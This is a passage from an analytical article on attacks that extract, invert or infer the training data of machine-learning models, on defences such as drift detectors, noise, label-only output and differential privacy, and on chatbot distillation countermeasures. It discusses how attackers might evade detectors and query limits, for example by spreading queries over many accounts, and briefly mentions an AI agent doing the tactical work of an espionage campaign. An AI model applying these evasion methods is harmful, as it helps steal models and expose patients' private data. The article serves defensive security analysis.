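| PRADA | 61.2% | 2.1% | 45.1 ms |
| Agreement check only | 55.4% | 0.8% | 13.8 ms |
| Drift check only | 41.2% | 0.5% | 12.9 ms |
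| Both checks | 21.6% | 1.4% | 14.2 ms |

The combined detector looks more effective than PRADA, with smaller drawbacks, but the paper does not define attack success. The 84.9% success rate it gives for an undefended target matches none of the agreement rates it reports for DiMEx on CIFAR-10. It also gives no false-positive rate, so the 1.4% loss of accuracy could mean that many honest users occasionally get a worse answer or that a few get no answer at all. The attack did not adapt to the detector, so the results are probably a best case for the defence.

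The reasoning behind the drift check also contains a mistake. Thesia and Suthar expect honest users to score about 0 because their queries are independent. But successive steps are not independent, since each starts at the query where the previous one ended. If a step leads to an unusual picture, the next usually leads back towards ordinary ones. For three independent queries a, b and c with variance σ² around a common centre, (b − a)·(c − b) averages −σ², while the squared length of each step averages 2σ². The typical cosine is therefore about −0.5.

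That should make a steady search even easier to tell from honest use. But DiMEx sends a cloud of random variations around each point it tries, and the steps within a cloud should also average about −0.5. If the clouds are large, most of the attack would look like honest traffic by this measure, so it is unclear why the drift check worked as well as it did. Some honest users, such as a doctor who uploads photographs of a growing mole in date order, may also show a drift.

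Even a reliable version of this detector would work only against extraction. An insurer checking whether its customers were in the training data would send a series of unrelated photographs, as a busy clinic does, so the detector would have no unusual pattern to flag.

### Giving less detailed answers

The simplest defence is to return only the label, which removes the scores that an inversion network turns back into a picture. It also makes extraction less effective, since Shi and colleagues' surrogate gained far less from labels than from confidence vectors. Returning only the label is a weaker defence against membership inference, which can work with labels alone, but the label-only attack takes many near-identical queries per photograph, so the model's owner is more likely to notice it.

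Returning only labels would deprive doctors of useful information. A melanoma score of 0.55 calls for a second opinion and one of 0.95 for a biopsy, but doctors would see only "melanoma" in both cases. A hospital could send full scores to clinics it has verified and labels to everyone else. That would be harder for a service that anyone can join with an email address.

The owner can also keep the scores but add random noise. Ye and colleagues added noise with a variance of 0.1 to every score and repeated their attacks on two datasets.

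| Attack and measure | CIFAR-10: no noise | CIFAR-10: noise | IMDB: no noise | IMDB: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction: surrogate's accuracy | 81.6% | 74.5% | 80.6% | 72.4% |
| Membership inference: AUC | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Membership inference: TPR at 1% FPR | 3.2% | 2.2% | 4.4% | 2.7% |
| Inversion: mean squared error | 0.367 | 0.475 | 0.883 | 0.972 |
| Inversion: right class | 60.8% | 58.3% | 61.7% | 58.6% |

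They conclude that noise is moderately effective against extraction but has limited impact on the other two attacks, which they say rely more on patterns in the scores than on exact values. The impact on membership inference was limited partly because the attack found so few members even without noise. Noise cut the share it found by 31% on CIFAR-10 and 39% on IMDB. Testing noise against their attack with 256 shadow models would have been more informative.

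Noise with a variance of 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.32, which is large for scores between 0 and 1. Suppose a two-class melanoma classifier gives a patient 0.81 for melanoma and 0.19 for harmless mole. After independent noise is added to both scores, the harmless class scores higher about 8% of the time. If the original scores are 0.6 and 0.4, this happens about a third of the time. Ye and colleagues do not report how often the noise changed the target's answers. No hospital could accept that many errors to make a surrogate seven points worse. On CIFAR-10, the noise left the surrogate less accurate than the one Shi and colleagues built without using the target's answers.

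### Training the model to reveal less

The most direct defence against membership inference is to train the model so that its outputs are more alike for records it was trained on and records it wasn't. Ordinary measures against overfitting are a good start, and the transfer learning that Jebreel and Sánchez tested did not reduce accuracy for honest users.

Differential privacy goes further and gives a mathematical guarantee. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

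Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the outcome, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure, such as 1 in 100,000. Developers usually enforce this limit by capping how far any single example can move the model's parameters in a training step and adding random noise to each step.

The formula puts a ceiling on membership inference. Let S be all the models that would lead an insurer to flag a certain customer. The chance of a flag if her photograph was in the training data is then at most e^ε times the chance if it was not, plus δ, so TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ. With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, no attack can find more than about 2.7% of members. With ε = 3, the ceiling is 20%, still below the 24.7% that Ye and colleagues found with 256 shadow models. With ε = 8, the ceiling is almost 3,000 times the false-positive rate,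 so the formula gives no useful guarantee at a rate of 1%, although real attacks usually fall well short of the ceiling.

Differential privacy's guarantee holds for any attacker, whatever their data or computing power, so a better image generator or a cleverer agent cannot break it. This makes it unusually well suited to these attacks. Ye and colleagues mention using differential privacy to add noise to a model's answers but don't test it. With this method, each answer uses up part of the privacy allowance, so the owner has to limit the number of queries. If the owner adds the noise during training instead, the guarantee covers any number of queries.

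Private training lowers accuracy. De, Berrada and colleagues reported in 2022 that a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 was 81.4% accurate, a record for private training. Comparable networks trained without privacy exceed 95%. The drop was much smaller when they started from a network already trained on a very large collection of other images. Such a network reached 86.7% on ImageNet with ε = 8, 4.3 points below the best result without privacy at the time. The hospital could also start from a pretrained network, but the privacy guarantee would cover only its own photographs, not those in the earlier collection.

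Language models lose more capability under differential privacy. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters that it trained from the start with ε of at most 2 for any stretch of 1,024 tokens. Google said the model's abilities were similar to those of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Few customers would choose such a chatbot except for its privacy.

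Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov also found in 2019 that private training reduces accuracy most for groups with few examples. The privacy guarantee limits how much any one record can influence the model, so the model cannot learn much from only a few. A diagnostic model trained this way would therefore be least accurate for patients with rare diseases, whose presence in the data is the most revealing.

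Differential privacy does little against the other two attacks. A surrogate copies the target's general behaviour, which the guarantee does not protect. Against inversion, the protection weakens as the attacker draws on more records. If a face recogniser learned one person from ten photographs, the limit on their combined influence is a factor of e^(10ε), which is over 20,000 even at ε = 1. The developer would have to apply the guarantee to each person instead of each photograph, but a recogniser that is barely allowed to depend on any one person could not learn to recognise them.

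### Protecting a chatbot's reasoning

Developers of leading chatbots have more evidence of an attack than the hospital does, because the campaigns against them involve thousands of accounts and huge numbers of queries. In February 2026 Anthropic relied mostly on finding those accounts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* lists tools for detecting coordinated accounts and attempts to draw out the model's reasoning. Anthropic also began to verify educational, research and start-up accounts more strictly, so some students and small companies had to prove their identity because others had posed as them.

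On 12 October 2026, Anthropic said in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* that early evidence suggests new methods have reduced distillers' harvest of Claude's reasoning transcripts by around 90 to 99%. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three groups of measures.

- Anthropic controls where the reasoning can go. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that, with two recent models, accounts opened since 31 August to build on Claude cannot alter certain parts of an earlier conversation. Older models with weaker safeguards can no longer reread reasoning that newer ones produced. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made a request can use the resulting transcript.
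- A two-stage classifier looks for requests that try to extract the reasoning, directly or indirectly.
- Anthropic bans accounts, limits their use and charges for some blocked requests. It links accounts by such things as similar wording, payment methods and timing, and says it has sometimes banned them less than two hours after a campaign began.

Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* explains the advantage of two stages in an earlier system for blocking harmful requests. A classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier. The first classifier can be overcautious because a false flag only causes a second check. If it wrongly flagged 5% of honest requests and the second classifier upheld 1% of those flags, only 0.05% of honest requests would be refused.

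Anthropic puts its classifier's false-positive rate at less than 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. That is low, but the number of requests is enormous. At a rate of 0.1%, the classifier would block 1,000 of every million honest requests. If distillers sent 1,000 requests alongside that million and the classifier caught them all, half of the blocked requests would come from honest customers.

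Honest customers may also have to pay for requests that Anthropic wrongly refuses. Since 24 September, KultureGeek reports, Anthropic has billed for some requests that it blocks before Claude answers, to make repeated attempts expensive. Some companies had to adapt their software to the new handling of reasoning. Anthropic says it has itself turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic.

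OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an even larger improvement, measured in a different way. OpenAI ran automated attacks to recover the reasoning behind a model's answer to an earlier prompt. On average, they succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. At those rates, an attacker would need about 500 attempts per transcript instead of about two, and someone who fails hundreds of times is much easier to spot. OpenAI changed the model and the safeguards together, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

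In their joint advisory in September, American security agencies suggested another approach, which is to alter the answers given to suspected copiers. A developer might change only the few sentences in a transcript that most influence where the reasoning goes, so that the transcript still reads well but is less useful for training a copy. This is worse than a refusal for honest customers who are wrongly suspected, because they can complain about a refusal or go elsewhere, but might rely on an altered answer without ever finding out.

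### How far to trust the reported reduction

Nobody outside Anthropic has checked the reported drop of 90 to 99%. KultureGeek notes that the company measured the drop itself, and that a drop on Anthropic's platform does not prove that distillers have given up or stopped using other providers. Anthropic has an interest in reporting success to customers and to a government it has asked for help.

Even if Anthropic is entirely honest, it could also overstate the reduction in extraction, because it can count only the extraction it recognises. Suppose distillers used to collect 100 units of reasoning, all of which Anthropic later identified. If they now collect 25 units and Anthropic identifies only 5, it would report a 95% reduction when the true one was 75%. An outside auditor could test this by running disguised extraction attempts, with Anthropic's agreement, and checking how many the company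 found.

A 90% reduction might still leave a copier with enough transcripts. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the developers' industry body, says that a copy's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier obtains. That suggests fewer transcripts mean a worse copy, but each extra transcript may soon add little. Cutting the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February by 90% to 99% would leave between 160,000 and 1.6 million. Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 transcripts to nearly double an open model's score on a mathematics competition. A copier who wants a leading model's abilities across many kinds of long task probably needs far more, so the measures should hinder this broad copying more than the copying of a single skill.

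### Conversations that somebody else collected

These account checks don't work if the copier never contacts the developer. In 2023, researchers from Berkeley and other universities trained a chatbot called Vicuna on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on a public website. Those users were ordinary customers, so OpenAI would have had no suspicious accounts to find.

A company could also buy such conversations. The security firm Koi reported in December 2025 that browser extensions with about 8 million users were recording conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots, and that the extensions' publisher shared the records with a data broker. Koi did not claim that any AI developer had bought them. The resellers who provide access to Claude in China are another possible source, because every question and answer passes through their systems.

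Bought records of customers' conversations with a model are less useful to a copier than answers to the copier's own questions. The copier cannot choose what customers ask, and many of their questions will be about everyday topics such as recipes and holidays. The records also contain only what the customers could read, so hiding the model's reasoning from customers still keeps it from the copier.

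A watermark might help the developer prove afterwards what happened. The model slightly favours certain words according to a secret pattern, which stays in the text when it is passed on. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues found in 2024 that a model trained on watermarked text shows traces of the pattern, even if only 5% of its training text carried the watermark. Thesia and Suthar are less hopeful about watermarks in classifiers. They say extraction often removes them, and point out that such evidence is useful only after the theft. It would be most useful in a lawsuit, where a court would have to decide whether training on somebody else's conversations was unlawful.

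### What a generator's provider could do

The provider of an image generator has the least evidence of an attack, because the attacker's prompts look harmless. But it can add invisible watermarks to the pixels of its pictures, as several large providers already do. If providers gave classifier owners a way to check for these watermarks, the hospital could automatically reject marked photographs. This would rarely affect honest patients, who have no reason to submit a generated picture of a mole. Checking for watermarks would be more reliable than asking GPT-4o to guess, but the watermark would have to survive if an attacker shrank the picture to 32 by 32 pixels, as Ye and colleagues did.

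Anyone who runs a downloaded model can decide whether it marks its images as AI-generated. The developer controls only what the model learns before release. A developer could leave clinical photographs out of the training data so that the model drew melanomas badly, but could not realistically leave out common subjects such as cats. Removing clinical photographs would also affect every later user, including teachers, medical illustrators and researchers who want synthetic images to protect patients' privacy. It would not change models that people have already downloaded.

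Chatbot developers can cooperate against these attacks more easily than hospitals can, because one company is often both the provider of the generative model and the target, and its competitors face the same campaigns. The Tribune reports that Anthropic wants model developers and the cloud companies that host their models to work together against distillation. A hospital has no comparable arrangement with the makers of image generators, so it has to rely mostly on how it trains its classifier and how much detail the classifier returns.

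## Why these attacks get less attention, and whether they should

In January 2025 Ye and colleagues wrote that research on the malicious use of generative AI "predominantly focuses on cyberattacks", and called their paper an early warning about attacks on models. These attacks may have been overlooked, in which case the warning is useful. But security staff may also have considered them and rightly decided that they had more urgent problems. A hospital, for example, has little reason to pay for defences if nobody is attacking its classifier.

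### How neglected the attacks are

Researchers have written a lot about attacks on models in general. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) mentions several thousand articles on AI security. Three of the six attacks it treats as the most studied reveal something about a model or its data: extraction, membership inference and attribute inference. Wang and Luan list separate surveys of extraction, membership inference and inversion. Kiribuchi and colleagues wrote their guide partly because there is so much research that newcomers struggle to get an overview.

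Ye and colleagues claim more narrowly that few people had studied using generative AI to *carry out* these attacks. Even this depends on what counts as generative AI, since researchers had used small, purpose-built generative networks in such attacks for years. The claim is more accurate for general-purpose generators.

Reviews of AI as an attacker's tool contain little about models as targets. According to *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025), Mirsky and colleagues identified 33 ways attackers could use AI and grouped them under headings such as credential theft, exploit development and stealth. Model theft is one of the 33, under information gathering. The people they surveyed in universities and industry considered impersonation the biggest threat.

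None of the 11 studies that Al-Azzawi and colleagues reviewed examined an attack on a machine-learning model. This partly reflects how and when they searched. They ran their searches in mid-2023, using phrases such as "AI cyber attack" and "offensive cyber operations", which papers on extraction seldom use. Schröer, Apruzzese and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, used many more sources, with 95 papers, 38 briefings from security conferences, a survey of 549 people and the opinions of 12 experts. They consider risks to humans and to systems, and would presumably count a trained model as just another system. Girhepuje and colleagues, by contrast, devote half of their survey to attacks on AI.

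AI developers' safety frameworks leave these attacks out for a different reason. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. It is meant for severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Using membership inference to learn which patients were in a hospital's training data would fall far short of that threshold, even if the attack worked perfectly. Readers therefore can't tell from its absence whether OpenAI has overlooked it.

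The copying of language models is no longer neglected. Since February 2026 it has led to company reports, a joint advisory from three American agencies and a congressional investigation. Inference and inversion have had no similar response, although officials know about them. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* lists the gathering of information about training data among 12 kinds of attack, and European data-protection authorities expect developers to test for both inference and inversion. But no company has published a report saying that somebody used either attack against its customers.

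### The case that this is an oversight

One explanation is that these attacks belong to two fields, and specialists in each can reasonably leave them to the other. *Exploiting AI for Attacks* (Schröer, Pajola and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes adversarial AI, meaning attacks on AI systems, from offensive AI, meaning attacks that use AI, and describes where the two overlap. Using an image generator to copy a classifier belongs in the overlap. A specialist in adversarial AI may see the generated images as just more queries, while a specialist in offensive AI is more likely to be looking for phishing and malware.

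A second explanation is that victims rarely notice, since nothing of theirs goes missing. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they would be to notice an attack. The answers averaged about 50, with a quarter below about 25 and a quarter above about 75, as if people had picked numbers at random. Grosse and colleagues judged the answers too uninformative to analyse, but the answers do suggest that the people who run these models don't know whether they would notice an attack.

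An attack that nobody notices also doesn't appear in official statistics. The GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach of personal data starts only when the organisation becomes aware of the breach. Victims notice a ransomware attack because their computers stop working and somebody demands money, but an attacker using membership inference has no reason to contact the hospital.

The history of distillation fits this explanation well. According to the American agencies, the copying had begun by late 2024, more than a year before it became a major political subject. That change came after companies with complete logs, security teams and a commercial grievance published their findings. A hospital has much less of all three, and the patients, who would suffer most from membership inference, have none. If attention depends on the victim's ability to investigate and complain, it is a poor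 measure of the harm an attack does.

### The case that attackers have better options

The best-known version of the opposite case is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), which argues that the attackers who get past machine-learning systems mostly use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore not prioritised defences against sophisticated attacks. The paper grew out of a week-long seminar on machine-learning security in July 2022.

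Apruzzese and colleagues draw some of their evidence from phishing, where detectors use machine learning to recognise fake login pages. They examined 100 pages designed to evade such a detector and found tricks like blurring or cropping a company's logo, which require neither white-box access nor a surrogate model. They also analysed entries to a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors.

People who want private data probably also prefer simple methods. In February 2024, intruders used stolen login details to break into Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical claims and payments. Its parent company paid a $22 million ransom and later estimated that the breach affected about 190 million people. By comparison, even the best membership attack that Ye and colleagues tested would miss most patients and, for those it found, reveal only that their records were in the training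 data.

Attackers also have easier alternatives to inversion. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue describes two people in China who defeated the face-recognition check on a local tax system and collected $77 million with fake invoices. They bought high-definition photographs of faces on an online black market, then used software that fed doctored versions to the system in place of a phone's camera. An inversion attack on a face recogniser tries to reconstruct such faces, but the results would have been harder to get than the photographs and worse likenesses.

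Many models are also harder to reach than academic papers assume. Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI, mostly in Europe and North America. They asked how many queries an outsider could send to each respondent's system, and compared the answers with the number of queries that 40 published extraction attacks needed. Of the respondents, 19.1% did not answer.

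| Queries | Systems that allow an outsider this many | Extraction attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 10 |
| No limit | 15.6% | – |

The attack on CIFAR-10 by Ye and colleagues takes at least 62,500 queries, so it would be possible against between 17% and 24% of these systems. Query limits affect membership inference less because it can take a single query per person. It requires access to inputs and outputs, which 37.3% of respondents gave outsiders. The version for targets that return only labels takes 200 queries per photograph, so it would exceed the limit on many systems before it had tested one patient.

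Grosse and colleagues suggest that the small number of exposed systems may help to explain why earlier research found so few incidents. It can be only part of the explanation, because 35.3% of respondents gave outsiders what extraction generally requires, which would leave plenty of targets if attackers were keen to copy ordinary classifiers. Query limits can also be weaker than they look. If a service allows 100 queries per account, an attacker can send 62,500 by using 625 accounts. The laboratories that Anthropic accused of copying Claude used about 24,000 accounts.

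### Weak points in both explanations

The evidence from phishing concerns evasion, which means tricking a detector into making a mistake. Defenders can see evasion because a phishing page that gets through eventually reaches a customer who complains, which is why Apruzzese and colleagues could collect 100 such pages. Nobody could collect 100 membership attacks in the same way, so the phishing cases cannot show that attackers avoid them. They show how attackers behave when a simple method gets them what they want. There may be no simple method for getting some private facts, for example if the insurer can't buy the hospital's records on a black market.

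The sceptics' argument also dates from a time when attacks on models took skill. A general-purpose generator can now supply the queries and an agent can run the standard attacks, so real attackers can write a prompt even if they don't compute gradients. This makes the attacks easier but doesn't make the results more valuable, so it weakens only the part of the argument about effort.

Expert opinion about what attackers can do has become outdated before. In a paper whose final version appeared in January 2023, Mirsky and colleagues concluded that AI was not mature enough for agents to carry out attacks without human supervision. Less than three years later, Anthropic reported the espionage campaign in which an agent did most of the tactical work, although people still supervised it.

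A shortage of incidents cannot fully explain the difference in attention either. In their review of AI-driven cyberattacks, Al-Azzawi and colleagues acknowledged only a few reported cases, but researchers studied the subject anyway because they expected more. The sceptics can reply that phishing and malware were already doing enormous damage, so anything that made them cheaper was an obvious worry. Extraction and membership inference had no comparable record before generative AI, and that was a good reason to worry about them less.

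The survey by Grosse and colleagues casts some doubt on the idea that companies made a considered judgement. If they had, one might expect people who knew more about AI security to give outsiders less access, or different access, but the survey found no significant relationship between the two. Grosse and colleagues think business models or the type of application may better explain the differences in access. But because they tested 56 relationships at once, they used a very strict significance threshold. A correlation weaker than about 0.23 would not have passed it, so the survey could have missed modest effects of security knowledge.

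The oversight explanation also has a problem, because it can account for almost any lack of evidence. If there are no reports of membership inference, its supporters can say that the victims didn't notice. To be very useful, the explanation has to predict something that would look different if the attacks weren't happening.

### What incident records can show

How much we can infer from the lack of reported attacks depends on how often victims notice and report them. Suppose attackers carry out 1,000 membership attacks a year on medical classifiers, and victims notice and report one in 500. We would then expect two reports a year, and a year without any would happen about 14% of the time. A year without reports would therefore be moderately good evidence that there are fewer than 1,000 attacks a year. If victims report only one in 10,000, a year without reports would happen about 90% of the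 time and would be almost no evidence of this. The survey question that might have helped to estimate the reporting rate produced unusable answers.

The records are also biased towards attacks by people who want them known, since criminals have good reason to keep theirs quiet. In 2019 two security researchers, Will Pearce and Nick Landers, copied the model that the email-security company Proofpoint used to score suspicious messages, using the scores visible in the headers of delivered emails. They used the copy to work out how to get messages past the real system, and published their results. The case is now in both ATLAS and the public register of software flaws.

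When Anthropic searched its logs, it found large-scale distillation of its chatbot. Before it published these findings, an outsider might have taken the lack of reported cases as a sign that nobody was copying chatbots on a large scale. The findings therefore support the oversight explanation for extraction from leading language models. But copying a chatbot takes so many queries that they form a pattern. Membership inference may take only a few, so an equally thorough search might miss an attack.

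Each attack calls for different evidence. To look for extraction of ordinary classifiers, several hundred owners could search their old logs for long runs of noisy copies of the same picture, or for invisible watermarks from commercial image generators. They could also set up decoy classifiers, as security researchers do with fake servers. A decoy has no honest customers, so anyone who sends it 10,000 evenly distributed pictures is probably trying to copy it. If the logs and decoys showed no sign of extraction over a year or two, that would be good evidence that the sceptics are right about these classifiers, because extraction would have left traces.

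Membership inference leaves few traces in logs, so it makes more sense to look for its results. Criminals advertise stolen card numbers whether or not the cardholders have noticed the theft. If membership inference were profitable, criminals would probably be selling lists of likely patients, and police would occasionally find shadow models on seized computers. Regular finds of this kind would show that the attacks have been overlooked. A continued absence of finds would be evidence against a criminal market, but much weaker evidence against private use by insurers or employers, which might come to light only in a lawsuit.

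Until someone does this work, the sceptics have the better case on inference and inversion. Their best evidence comes from experiments showing that these attacks usually reveal little, so it does not depend on victims noticing an attack. An attacker who knew this would usually choose another method. The main exceptions are attackers who already suspect that a particular person was a patient, and those who target face recognisers, from which inversion can reveal more. These attacks need less attention than ransomware, but a hospital whose training data would reveal a diagnosis should still test its classifier, because the effort is small compared with the harm that could follow from wrongly assuming it is safe.

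### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union has already decided that some model owners must consider these attacks, regardless of the incident records. Article 15 of the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their weaknesses. Where appropriate, security measures must address poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and "confidentiality attacks". The article does not define confidentiality attacks, but the Act's introduction mentions membership inference as an example of an attack on a trained model. Extraction and inversion also fit the ordinary meaning of "confidentiality attacks".

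These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants. The later one is for AI in products that already need safety approval under other European laws. The developer of a skin-lesion classifier sold as a medical device would probably have until August 2028.

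Article 15, which mentions confidentiality attacks, does not cover a chatbot simply because it is powerful. A separate article of the Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity, so the attacks that get the most political attention come under that article.

Grosse and colleagues consider the words "where appropriate" crucial, because not every attack is possible against every system. A hospital that gives outsiders no access to its classifier has little need to protect it against their queries. They also argue that regulation is necessary, since security does not seem to be the main factor in how much access companies give. But the wording still allows the same dispute. A developer could cite the lack of reported membership attacks as a reason to do nothing, and an authority could answer that victims would not have noticed them. A test on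 the developer's own model would give both of them better evidence.
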